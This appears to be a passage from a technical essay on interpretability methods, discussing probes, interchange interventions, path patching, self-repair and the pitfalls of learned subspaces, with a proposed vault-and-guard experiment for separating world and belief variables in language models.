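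A nonlinear probe classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its internal state at the latest move until the probe classified one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They made the same change in each layer from the fourth onward, then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board.

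Flipping one disc can make moves legal or illegal on other squares, so the network can't predict the legal moves just by repeating the edit. After the edit, it made an average of 0.12 errors per board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. Without the edit, its predictions would have had 2.68 errors on the same boards. On boards that no legal game can reach, the figures were 0.06 and 2.59, so the network can't have memorized the continuations from its training games.

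The experiment compared the edited model only with the unedited one. A random edit of the same size would have been a useful second control, but its absence matters less here than in a test with two possible answers, because a random edit would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the right list of legal moves.

Li and colleagues could not read the board well with linear probes, whose error rates stayed above 20%, because of how they labeled the discs. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that later researchers could read the board with a linear probe when they labeled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, and that edits along the probe's directions changed the predicted moves in the same way. A search for the guard's belief could fail for a similar reason if the network represents, say, whether the guard is mistaken rather than what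 he believes.

The Othello network's steps of updating the board and using it to predict legal moves overlap across layers, although they are often described as happening one after the other, as in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). In one example from Li and colleagues, a probe on the layer after the first edit showed the original disc again, and the change lasted only after they repeated the edit in later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) notes that editing a single layer also had some effect, but argues that controlling a world model may require edits at several layers because the network builds and uses it across many.

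Another problem with reading a state without editing it is that the probe may have learned the task by itself. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, studied a transformer trained on programs that move a robot around a grid. The training texts gave only the robot's first and last positions, and they trained probes to predict the positions in between from the network's state. To separate the probe's contribution from the network's, they retrained the probe on labels produced by giving the same instructions different meanings. If the probe does better on the true meanings even though they are no easier to learn, some of its accuracy comes from the network. They did not change the network's state, so their results don't show whether the network uses these positions.

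*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the Othello work to a network trained on real chess games. Karvonen found a representation of the board and edited it to confirm that it affects the network's moves. He also found an estimate of the player's skill, and adding a skill direction to the network's internal state raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times.

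The skill result shows why a predicted move is a poor physical readout. In a real game, people choose moves based on what they believe the board to be. Because both players can see the whole board, a variable for the board and a variable for a player's belief about it would agree in nearly every game, and editing either could change the predicted moves. A game that hides part of the board from one player would distinguish the two variables.

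### Editing the motion of objects

Networks that predict physical motion avoid this problem because their scenes contain no people. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied small networks that predict how two round objects move and collide in a closed arena. Each network receives noisy positions and velocities and updates a state of 192 numbers at every time step.

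Liu and Chen wanted to change an object's velocity inside the network and let the network compute the rest. They first recorded, in 1,024 cases, how the network's state differs when one component of the observed velocity is different. They extracted four directions from these differences and fitted a formula that uses the current motion and the requested velocity to calculate the size of the change along each direction. In each test, they added this change to the state once. The network then predicted the next 12 steps without further observations, and they compared its predictions with a simulator's.

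If the edited object later hits the other one, the unedited object's path should change too. In three newly trained networks, between 71% and 100% of the edits met all the criteria, depending on the network and on whether the scene involved a collision. In scenes without collisions, one network fell short of the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random changes of the same size failed in all three networks. The controls with no edit, an edit to the wrong object, and an edit at the wrong time also gave the expected results.

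Edits to position did not pass these controls. An edit can bring the predicted path closer to the right one for reasons unrelated to the intended variable, so a closer path alone doesn't show that the edit changed that variable. The successful velocity edits were also made in networks trained partly on trajectories with sudden velocity changes, which may have made them easier to edit than ordinary networks.

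In *Compact but Moving*, Chen and Liu (2026) then followed the change through the network's later steps. After one step, most of the change had left its original four-dimensional subspace, which contained between 0.8% and 13.7% of it, measured by squared length. They also used a linear approximation at each step to calculate where the network's dynamics would carry the four original directions. The resulting subspace contained 87% to 97% of the change after one step and 88% to 98% after twelve.

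A researcher who checked only the original subspace would therefore have concluded that the network had lost the edit, even though the edit was still affecting the predictions. In a language model, the directions that represent a world variable could also change from one layer or word to the next, so we can't assume that directions found in one place apply elsewhere.

Edits to larger networks that predict video have been less successful. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three such networks, each on three simulated environments. They let the network predict four frames on its own, edited its state once during the next frame, then let it continue for eight more. They used the same actions and random noise in edited and unedited runs, and scored features of the predicted images, such as the terrain in a platform game or the position of a pole balancing on a cart.

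Copying in the state that the network would have had after seeing the real frame improved later predictions in all nine combinations of network and environment, by an average of 0.9 to 10.8 percentage points. In one example from the platform game, the edit raised terrain accuracy from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later, accuracy had fallen to 70.0%, compared with 61.3% in an unedited run.

They also tested ten methods that had to work out the correction without seeing the real frame. Copying the state worked better than the best of these in eight of the nine combinations. A method based on DAS changed later accuracy by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. These results don't show that subspace exchanges fail in video models, because the methods had at most a few dozen training examples and a harder task than an interchange intervention, which takes its values from a source run. Still, copying a whole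 state can change the predicted future when narrower edits barely do. A whole state carries many variables at once, so this effect does little to help label any one of them.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to measure both a physical readout and a person's report under the same intervention. The motion experiments don't involve people, and the texts about Anna's cup include no physical readout. A researcher could ask a language model for both when it reads about the vault.

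Suppose every text begins with a list of objects and their weights, says which object is on the pedestal, and describes the camera feed. A looped feed always shows the diamond. Each text mentions the sealed scale but never gives its reading.

| Text | Objects, in the order listed | On the pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Base | diamond 200 g, vase 600 g, bell 400 g | diamond |
| Source | diamond 700 g, bell 300 g, vase 500 g | bell |

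We exchange a candidate subspace and ask the model for the scale's reading. If it answers 400 g, the exchange carried the identity of the object, and the model then found the bell's weight in the base text. An answer of 300 g means the exchange carried a finished reading from the source. If the model answers 600 g, the exchange probably carried a label such as "second in the list", like the ordering IDs that Prakash and colleagues found. The weights all begin with different digits, so we can tell the answers apart even in models that split numbers into digits.

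We then ask what the guard will report. The next table shows the prediction for each kind of subspace when the source has a live or a looped feed, assuming that the exchange of *S* in H1 comes before the model computes the guard's belief.

| Subspace holds | Scale | Report: live base, live source | Report: looped base, live source | Report: live base, looped source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S* in H1 | 400 g | bell | diamond | bell |
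| *S* in H2 | 400 g | diamond | diamond | diamond |
| *B* | 200 g | bell | bell | diamond |
| both *S* and *B* | 400 g | bell | bell | diamond |
| the finished scale reading | 300 g | diamond | diamond | diamond |

The most informative result would be "bell" in the last column for H1. The guard reports a diamond in both original texts, in the base because there is one and in the source because the footage is looped. If he reports a bell after the exchange, the model can't have copied that report from either run and must have combined the new object with the working camera in the base text. The column before it, which uses a looped base, is a control for the possibility that the exchange simply makes the word "bell" more likely everywhere.

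To find the subspace, we would train only on the scale's reading, using bases and sources that both have looped feeds, so that only the object on the pedestal differs and the guard's belief stays the same. We would keep all the reports, and every scene with a live feed, for testing. We could also use sources with an empty pedestal to test a second physical readout, such as the light beam. If a subspace trained on the scale also controls the beam, it is unlikely to be a variable about the scale alone.

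We should make the exchange in the story, before the question begins, so that either question can follow the same exchange. If we made it at the last word of the question, the runs for the two questions would already have different states, and we might learn only the direction of an answer word, as may have happened with the sorting rule.

An exchange in the story could still fail because the original sentence about the diamond remains in the text, and the model can look it up again when it reads the question. We would try exchanging the subspace at every word from that sentence to the end of the story and over several layers, as in the Othello experiment. This is easier if the base and source have the same sentence structure. If it still fails, we would also have to search the question, as with the lookbacks.

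Several of Liu and Chen's controls carry over to text. Each story could include a second vault with its own scale and guard, and exchanging the first vault's variable should not change the answers about the second. We could also ask what the first vault's scale showed the day before, and that answer should stay the same. We could compare every result with the effect of exchanging random subspaces at the same words and layers.

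Many small models may get these questions wrong even without an exchange. When Steele and colleagues asked models to derive values for eight objects from a rule, the strongest models were right 90% to 100% of the time, but an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right only 31% of the time. One vault is easier to follow than eight objects, but the texts about the guard also require the model to work out what he can see. A researcher would therefore probably need a fairly large model with open weights.

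## How shared computation makes the results misleading

A clear result in the vault experiment could still support the wrong causal diagram, because the network answers both questions from the same text, using the same layers and the same final step that turns a state into words. One exchange can therefore change both answers for reasons unrelated to what the subspace represents, or fail to change an answer that depends on it.

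### A common ancestor

Exchanging the state at the word "diamond" or "empty" in the first layer amounts to editing the text, and it can make H2 look like H1. Looped scenes don't reveal this error, because both of H2's computations receive the source's vault together with the base's camera feed. The network's answers therefore match H1's predictions for exchanging *S* on both readouts in all 16 pairs.

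After some number of layers, an exchange at a word no longer has the same effect as editing the text. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, corrupted some of the numbers in a sequence and then restored the network's state at one position at a time. In the first layer of a 10-layer transformer, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By layers 3 to 4, restoring an intact position had the larger effect, and in the late layers almost all the effect was at the position of the prediction. Pretrained language models showed the same shift, at depths that varied with the task. An exchange that works only at the original word, and only in the earliest layers, is therefore poor evidence for a world variable.

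Choosing a later layer doesn't solve this problem, because attention may simply have copied the word to another position. A better control uses texts in which no single word determines what is on the scale. Suppose a curator puts the diamond on either the north or the south pedestal, a colleague either switches the contents of the two pedestals or leaves them alone, and the scale is in the north one. The diamond is on the scale if it started north and stayed, or started south and moved. Exchanging only the word for the starting place produces the source text's outcome in half the pairs, those in which the colleague did the same thing in both texts. If exchanging a subspace at one position produces the source's outcome in every pair and also controls the report as H1 predicts, the network has combined the two facts before the computations diverge. H1 calls that combined estimate *S*. Smaller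 models may not be able to follow the switch, which would make this control unusable for them.

### A common store or answer format

After separating, *S* and *B* may converge again by writing their results into the same directions, which later layers turn into a word. A subspace that carries the answer word will then control both readouts, even though the network represented the facts and the guard's belief separately until the last few layers.

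Using different answer words and earlier layers guards against this, as the section on method explains. Shared answer words might also explain a puzzle in the experiments by Steele and colleagues. Their belief and reality questions both had colors as answers, and one subspace controlled the answers to both. In the rule experiment, one question had a color as its answer and the other a name, and the two questions had separate subspaces, at least in Qwen2.5-3B. We would expect this pattern if the subspaces carried answer words.

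The check with materials does not rule out this explanation, because its two questions both had materials as answers. The high transfer early in the network is still the better evidence against it.

Shared words don't guarantee high transfer, either. Steele and colleagues also compared values that a text states with values the model has to work out, in counterfactual texts and in texts about paintings. The answers were apparently colors in every case. In Qwen2.5-14B, transfer from stated to derived values was 0.33 for counterfactuals and 0.64 for paintings, compared with 0.74 for beliefs. Transfer from derived to stated values was 0.86 for counterfactuals. This asymmetry disappeared in a second model, so the 0.33 may be particular to Qwen.

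Steele and colleagues offer a different explanation for the rule experiment. They suggest that the model rereads the stored color through different features when it reports the color and when it applies the rule, in which case the answer words wouldn't matter. The existing data can't distinguish these explanations, because the two experiments also differ in model size, in layer and in whether the second answer requires an inference. Shared words probably contribute near the output but are unlikely to account for the whole value slot.

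A rule whose answers are also colors would be a more direct test. Suppose blue objects go into the green box and red objects go into the brown box. The base object is red, the source object is blue, and the model has to name the color of the box. If the exchanged subspace carries the value that the rule uses, the answer changes from "brown" to "green". If it carries an answer word, the answer changes to "blue".

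### A chain from one answer to the other

Under H1, the report follows *S* on live bases because the network computes *B* from *S*. To avoid mistaking *S* for a belief variable, we need to know the path by which the exchange affected the report.

Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, showed how to define the effect that travels along some routes and not others. Let *R*(*s*, *b*) be the log-odds of "present" when the world variable is *s* and the belief variable is *b*. Log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of "present" divided by that of "missing", so a positive number means that the network answers "present". Let *B*(*s*) be the belief the network computes from *s* in the base scene. When *s* changes to *s*′, the effects on the report are:

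- total effect = *R*(*s*′, *B*(*s*′)) − *R*(*s*, *B*(*s*))
- direct effect = *R*(*s*′, *B*(*s*)) − *R*(*s*, *B*(*s*))
- indirect effect = *R*(*s*, *B*(*s*′)) − *R*(*s*, *B*(*s*))

An ordinary interchange intervention measures the total effect. We measure the direct effect by making the exchange while holding the belief at its old value, and the indirect effect by changing only the belief, to the value the exchange would have given it.

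Suppose a network mostly follows H1, but the facts also affect the guard's answer, so that *R* = 3*B* + *S*, with +1 for a diamond and −1 for an empty vault. In the base input, the vault holds a diamond, and we replace *S* with its value from an input where the vault is empty.

| What we change | Live base | Looped base |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | +4, present | +4, present |
| *S*, with *B* recomputed (total) | −4, missing | +2, present |
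| *S*, with *B* held (direct) | +2, present | +2, present |
| *B* alone, as *S* would have changed it (indirect) | −2, missing | +4, present |

On the live base, the total effect is −8, of which −6 goes through the guard's belief and −2 bypasses it. On the looped base, the belief stays the same whatever the vault holds, so the whole effect of −2 bypasses it. The leak doesn't change the guard's answer in the looped scene, so a researcher who recorded only words would miss it.

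The direct and indirect effects add up to the total here only because *R* is a weighted sum. If the network instead answered "missing" whenever *S* or *B* was empty, changing either one or both would flip the answer. Each route would then account for the entire effect, so asking what share runs through belief would make no sense.

*Path patching* measures these effects inside a network. To find the indirect effect, we run the base with *S* exchanged and store the value of *B*. We then run the base again with *S* untouched, insert the stored *B*, and read the report. To find the direct effect, we exchange *S*, restore *B* to its base value before the network uses it, and read the report.

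A *path-specific effect* extends the idea to any chosen set of routes, but a component can lie on both a chosen route and an excluded one. Suppose one component computes which object is on the pedestal and passes the result to both *B* and the report. To measure only the route through *B*, we need to give *B* the component's source value and the report its base value. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof that, in most settings, researchers can't identify direct and indirect effects from data when such a variable exists, since nobody can observe it with two values at once.

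In a network, we can copy it. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give every later component its own copy of whatever it reads. In a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, that each add their result to a running total, the output on input *x* becomes

*f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀,

with one copy of *x* for each of the four routes. Giving *x*₃ the source's value and the others the base's value isolates the route through both layers.

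A short list of routes may explain little, even for a well-studied mechanism. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the simplest account of how two attention heads in a small transformer continue a phrase that has appeared before. Its routes explained 28.2% of the heads' effect, and a longer list explained 48.6%. They also warn that overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average, which is another reason to score live and looped scenes separately. Path patching also can't tell us whether we have named component *B* correctly, because it only measures what passes through it.

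The chain can also run from the report to an event, and one version of this is easy to create by accident. Suppose we exchange *B*, let the network write the guard's answer, "missing", and then ask about the scale in the same conversation. The network may use the written answer as evidence that the diamond is gone. The physical readout would then follow the belief variable, even though no route from belief to readout existed inside the network before it wrote the answer. Asking each question in a separate run removes this route, but not the inference from belief to fact that H3 describes.

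### Two copies exchanged together

Suppose the network follows H2, and the subspace we found holds both *S* and *B*. Our exchange then replaces both. In live scenes the source's belief always matches the source's vault, so the scale and the report both match the source's answers. H1 predicts the same result from exchanging *S* alone. The claim that this subspace is H1's single world variable therefore scores 100% on both readouts for the four live pairs.

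With all 16 pairs, the scale still matches H1's prediction every time, but the report doesn't. The table compares the network's report with the one H1 predicts. Each cell covers two pairs, one with a diamond in the base vault and one with that vault empty, because this difference doesn't affect either report.

| Base feed | Source: diamond, live | Source: empty, live | Source: diamond, loop | Source: empty, loop |
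|---|---|---|---|---|
| live | both "present" | both "missing" | both "present" | network "present", H1 "missing" |
| loop | both "present" | network "missing", H1 "present" | both "present" | both "present" |

Two cells disagree, which makes four errors and a score of 12 out of 16. The claim that the exchange does nothing would score almost as well, matching the report in 10 pairs. The most informative error is in the second row, where the guard reports the diamond missing while looking at a recording of it. Exchanging the facts alone shouldn't give him that knowledge.

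Pairing live scenes with looped ones therefore reveals the mixture. We can separate its parts by training on the scale with looped scenes only, as before, then exchanging the learned subspace on a live base and checking whether the report still changes with it. Whole-state patching can't separate them because it always exchanges everything at the chosen place.

### Redundancy and self-repair

A readout that stays the same is just as hard to interpret, because the network may still get the same fact another way. It may hold a second copy of *S*, later layers may compensate for the change, or attention may retrieve the fact again from the sentence that says the diamond is on the pedestal.

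This can produce a convincing but wrong label. Suppose the network follows H1, and we exchange *S* on a live base just before the network computes the guard's belief. The belief changes, and the guard reports the diamond missing. When the network then processes the question about the scale, it looks up the vault sentence again and answers 200 g. We would expect the same result, "200 g, missing", from exchanging *B*. We can detect the mistake on a looped base, where the guard still says "present" after we exchange *S* but would change his report if we exchanged *B*.

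Researchers ablated whole components of a network and discovered that later layers can compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts and measured how much each later layer raised or lowered the score of the model's top answer. A later attention layer often raised the score more than before, and some late layers that normally lower it did so less. When the ablated layer was near the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

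Earlier researchers suspected that networks develop backups because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having backups. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out as the general explanation, because their model had backups despite being trained without dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and tested several models on ordinary text. They define *self-repair* as the difference between the actual change in the correct word's score and the change expected from the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

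The repair was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from word to word and sometimes exceeded the original effect. Part of it, possibly 30%, came from the rescaling that transformers apply to the state before choosing a word. Removing a head's output usually makes the state smaller, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

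In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that much of what looks like repair is a weakening of components that already opposed the signal. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, they reduced it in steps until it had the value for the opposite verdict. If a backup switched on only after a loss, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of these, 52 were *counterweights*, which push against the signal even without an intervention, so reducing the signal also reduces the push against it.

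This fits an earlier finding in GPT-2 Small. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), after researchers removed three heads that copy a name into the answer, two heads that work against the copying accounted for 39% of the compensation. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one answer position, and chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words about truth, so their result doesn't rule out backups that switch on elsewhere.

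This difference matters in the vault example. Suppose the log-odds of "200 g" are a weighted sum of three terms: *S*; *S*₂, a second copy of *S* that the exchange doesn't change; and *T*, the information the network extracts again from the vault sentence.

| Log-odds of "200 g" | Before the exchange | After exchanging *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 3*S* − *S*, with a counterweight | +2 | −2 |
| 3*S* + 3*S*₂, with a second copy | +6 | 0 |
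| 3*S* + 4*T*, with the text reread | +7 | +1 |

When we exchange *S*, the counterweight changes with it, so it weakens the answer by the same amount before and after, and the exchange still flips the answer. In an ablation, the same counterweight would make *S* look less important than it is, because setting *S* to 0 lowers the log-odds by only 2, whereas the direct contribution of *S* is 3. An interchange intervention is therefore less vulnerable to counterweights than an ablation, provided the counterweight reads the subspace we exchange. It is still vulnerable to second copies and to rereading.

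Networks can also recover from changes to the text. Garg and Beck's small transformers continued many number sequences correctly despite corrupted entries, even though they were trained only on intact sequences. On average, removing half or even all of the attention heads in a single layer had little effect on this ability. These experiments corrupted the input, not a stored variable, but they suggest that the words in a story that were not exchanged may be enough to restore the original answer.

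A researcher can look for the original value in later states and repeat the exchange at every word and layer where it reappears. Exchanging *S* by a quarter, a half and three quarters before exchanging it fully also helps distinguish a counterweight that is always present from a backup that switches on. With the counterweight, the log-odds change in a straight line as more of *S* is exchanged, while with the backup the line bends. But exchanging in more places makes it more likely that the network enters a state that no text produces, which can activate hidden pathways.

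### Unequal sensitivity

A shared variable can also control both answers but appear to control only one. Suppose the camera feed is live, the log-odds of "200 g" are 2*S*, and those of "present" are *S* + 0.7, perhaps because guards in the training data seldom reported a theft. An imperfect subspace captures three quarters of the difference between the two vaults, so the exchange moves *S* from +1 to −0.5. The log-odds of "200 g" fall from 2 to −1 and those of "present" fall from 1.7 to 0.2, so only the first answer changes.

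| Value of *S* | Scale | Guard's report |
|---|---|---|
| +1, diamond | 200 g (88%) | present (85%) |
| −0.5, after the exchange | 0 g (73%) | present (55%) |
| −1, empty vault | 0 g (88%) | missing (57%) |

The network answers correctly for both vaults, so the usual accuracy check reveals no problem. But the exchange flips the answer about the scale and not the answer about the report, so someone who counted flipped answers would conclude that the guard's belief doesn't depend on *S*.

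Measured in log-odds, however, the exchange moved both readouts by the same share of their natural ranges. The scale's log-odds go from +2 to −1, three quarters of the way to their value for an empty vault, −2. The report's go from 1.7 to 0.2, three quarters of the way to −0.3. Equal shares are only a rough guide in real networks, because the relation is rarely this linear and a readout that is close to certain may barely move even when the internal change is large.

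Steele and colleagues made a related check on their routers. The copied router gave the selected color a probability of about 99%, and the color from the source text never reached 8%, so counting answers did not hide a close second.

### What a double dissociation supports

Neuropsychologists face a similar problem when a patient with brain damage can do one task but not another, because the failed task may simply be harder. If a second patient shows the opposite pattern, difficulty alone can't explain both results, which together are called a *double dissociation*. For the vault, a double dissociation would require one exchange that changes the scale but not the report, and another that does the reverse.

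A single shared cause cannot explain why some exchanges flip only the scale and others flip only the report. Suppose both answers depend on one quantity, and each flips once that quantity has changed far enough. If some exchange flips only the scale, the scale needs a smaller change than the report. Any change large enough to flip the report would then flip the scale too, so no exchange could flip only the report.

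Many neuropsychologists went further and concluded that the brain has a separate component for each task. The psychologist David Plaut challenged this in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995), using an artificial network that pronounces words by way of their meanings. No part of the network was reserved for concrete or abstract words, yet damage to the route from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to the connections that correct a rough meaning impaired concrete words more. Concrete words had more features of meaning and relied more on the correction. The effects also varied from one lesion to the next, so Plaut cautioned against drawing conclusions from single patients. The same caution applies to a dissociation found with a single random seed, like the one in the rule experiment on Qwen.

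John Bullinaria and Nick Chater replied with simulations of their own in *Connectionist Modelling* (1995). They argued that double dissociations in networks without modules are mostly an artifact of the networks' small size, which lets a few units matter a great deal, and that they should disappear when the processing is spread over many units. Plaut's network is hard to classify as modular or non-modular because its two sets of connections did different jobs, but neither job was specific to one kind of word. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies made a more general reply in *Inference and Explanation in Cognitive Neuropsychology* (2003). They pointed out that no data logically entail a theory, so the useful question is whether separate components explain a double dissociation better than the alternatives do.

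A network with no belief variable can also give the correct answers for all four vault inputs. Let two neurons, *u* and *v*, both hold the vault state, +1 for a diamond and −1 for an empty vault. The log-odds of "200 g" are 3*u* + *v*, and those of "present" are *u* + 3*v*, plus 6 if the feed is looped. When the base input has a live feed and a diamond, replacing *u* with its value from an empty vault changes the log-odds to −2 for "200 g" and +2 for "present", so only the scale prediction changes. Replacing *v* instead gives +2 and −2, so only the report prediction changes.

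That is a perfect double dissociation between two copies of the same fact. It shows that the two answers don't depend on a single quantity at this place and that we can control them separately, but it doesn't show that *v* holds a belief. A looped base with a diamond does distinguish a copy of the fact from a belief, because exchanging *v* leaves the report at +4, "present", whereas exchanging a real belief variable would change it to "missing".

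Subspaces learned by a search need to be interpreted more cautiously than lesions. The search looks for directions that change one answer and, in the multi-task version, leave the other unchanged. It may succeed by exploiting small differences in how the model computes the two answers from the same information, as with *u* and *v*. Testing on new pairs can show that the separation is stable, but finding out what each subspace holds requires checking which values the exchanges produce in different scenes.

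Requiring a double dissociation on every base would also mean rejecting H1 when it is true. If H1 is true, *S* should control both answers on live bases, and the two variables should dissociate in both directions only on looped bases.

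## Tests of the method: random networks, planted pathways and whole-state controls

The neurons *u* and *v* carried a fact that the network used, but a learned subspace can also control an answer in a way the network never does on its own. Researchers have looked for this fault by running searches on untrained networks, planting false routes in trained ones, and comparing learned exchanges with whole-state patching, which copies the entire state and involves no learning. None of them measured both a physical readout and a person's report, so all of this section's claims about the vault are inferences from their results.

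### Random networks that match any algorithm

DAS looks for a linear subspace, but the theory of causal abstraction doesn't require one. A researcher may pass the state through any reversible function φ, exchange some of the resulting coordinates, and pass the result back through φ⁻¹. If φ is a rotation, this is ordinary DAS. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function at all. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task, with a perfect score on every exchange between real inputs. The proof assumes that:

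- the possible inputs form a list, as texts do
- different inputs produce different states in every layer
- in every layer, some state leads to each possible answer
- the network has room to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order
- the network answers correctly when nobody intervenes

No two inputs share a state, so a flexible enough function can identify the input from the state and do the algorithm's computation itself. It can work out the value the algorithm's variable would have and write that value into a separate coordinate. After the exchange, it can turn the new combination of coordinates into any state that produces the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists.

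Suppose a network has memorized the four vault inputs. It gives each one an arbitrary code and looks up both answers from the code, without computing *S* or *B*. To match H2, φ writes the vault state, the guard's belief and the feed into separate coordinates. When we replace *S* in the live scene with "empty", the coordinates describe an empty vault, a live feed and a guard who still believes the diamond is there. No input has this combination, so φ⁻¹ can map it to any unused state that makes the network answer "0 g, present". To match H1, φ⁻¹ maps to a state that produces "0 g, missing" instead. Both algorithms therefore score perfectly on the only exchange meant to distinguish them.

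Sutter and colleagues then trained such functions, using reversible neural networks for φ. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps worked less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. This drop disappeared with non-linear maps, so the drop alone doesn't show where the network holds its variables. The most complex maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

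Their other task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. The researchers tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With non-linear maps, the algorithm perfectly fitted untrained, randomly initialized models of every size. In the largest model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

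These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task, but their maps did not always work. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object stayed near 50% even with non-linear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. The maps for the naming task also failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem's φ is an extreme case of overfitting, and testing on new names is a good way to expose it.

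Restricting φ to linear maps prevents most of this, because a linear map can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the state and can't look up an input or run an algorithm. But it may miss a variable that the network stores in a non-linear form, while a more flexible map can supply a variable that the network doesn't contain, and there is no principle for choosing how flexible the map should be. Sutter and colleagues call this the *non-linear representation dilemma*. They intuitively preferred linear maps, since the results with those maps followed the model's progress, but couldn't give a formal reason. Linear maps may also learn part of the task, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

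For the vault, a flexible map could produce any of the verdicts (physical only, report only or both), depending on its training labels. It could even separate *S* from *B* in a network that has neither. One check is to repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the algorithm fits there too, the original fit is no evidence about what the trained network computes. Another check is to test with new people and objects.

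Keeping the guard's reports out of training also helps, as in the experiment proposed earlier. A map trained only on the scale has no labels for his reports, so it would match H1's predictions about them only by luck.

### A subspace that works through a dormant direction

Linear subspaces can also give a false result. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how, using a network of three hidden neurons whose output always equals its input *x*. The first and third neurons copy *x*, and the second is always 0. The output is twice the second neuron's value plus the third's, so on natural inputs only the third neuron affects the answer.

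The direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) weights the first two neurons equally. For a base input of 1 and a source input of −1, the coordinates along it are 0.71 and −0.71. Replacing the base's coordinate with the source's therefore adds −1.41 × (0.71, 0.71, 0), or (−1, −1, 0), to the base activations.

| | First neuron | Second neuron | Third neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in the output | 0 | 2 | 1 | |
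| Base input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source input | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Base after the exchange | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

The output becomes −1, as if the exchange had replaced the input, even though the third neuron still holds the base value. The first neuron varies with the input but is *disconnected* from the output. The second could affect the output but is *dormant*, because it never varies. The exchange takes the difference between the inputs from the disconnected neuron and uses it to change the dormant one. If we exchange both neurons completely, the second stays at 0 and the output doesn't change.

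Transformers have plenty of room for such directions. In each layer of GPT-2 Small, the small network that processes each position has 3,072 hidden units but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden units' activation space therefore have no effect on later computation.

Makelov and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on the naming task, exchanging states between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. Earlier research had traced the signal about name order from attention heads in layers 7 and 8 to heads in later layers, and had found no significant role for the hidden units of layer 8. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction in those hidden units and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows how much of the model's advantage for the right name over the wrong one each exchange removed on average. A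 value above 100% means that the model favored the wrong name on average.

| What they exchanged | Lead removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| learned direction in the hidden units | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| all the hidden units | −8% | 0.0% |
| learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| the same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
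| the whole residual stream at that position | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the hidden units depends on a part of their state that can't affect the output, and exchanging their whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks, although its disconnected part is only approximated, as the part that three important attention heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues found the same kind of false direction in a larger model's recall of facts. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything a position receives has to pass through it.

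Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and others, who had helped develop DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues, Wu's group argued that the illusion may come from particular ways of evaluating a subspace and depends on how causality is defined. They also disputed how common the illusion is in practice.

In the three-neuron network, the state's component along (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds *x* to the output, its component along (0.71, −0.71, 0) subtracts *x*, and the third neuron adds *x*. We can say that the third neuron carries the signal while the two directions cancel, or that the first direction carries the signal while the second direction and the third neuron cancel. Both descriptions fit every input and every exchange, so the choice between them depends on how we define carrying the signal.

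Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but reply that in a transformer the second description would have to mix components that do different jobs, and that strong signals seem unlikely to cancel almost exactly. The second point is open to doubt, because the study of truth judgments by Ahmad and colleagues found many directions that partly cancel a signal. A better argument is that DAS found directions with an even stronger effect after Makelov and colleagues replaced the layer's weights with random ones, and those directions can't be evidence of anything the layer learned.

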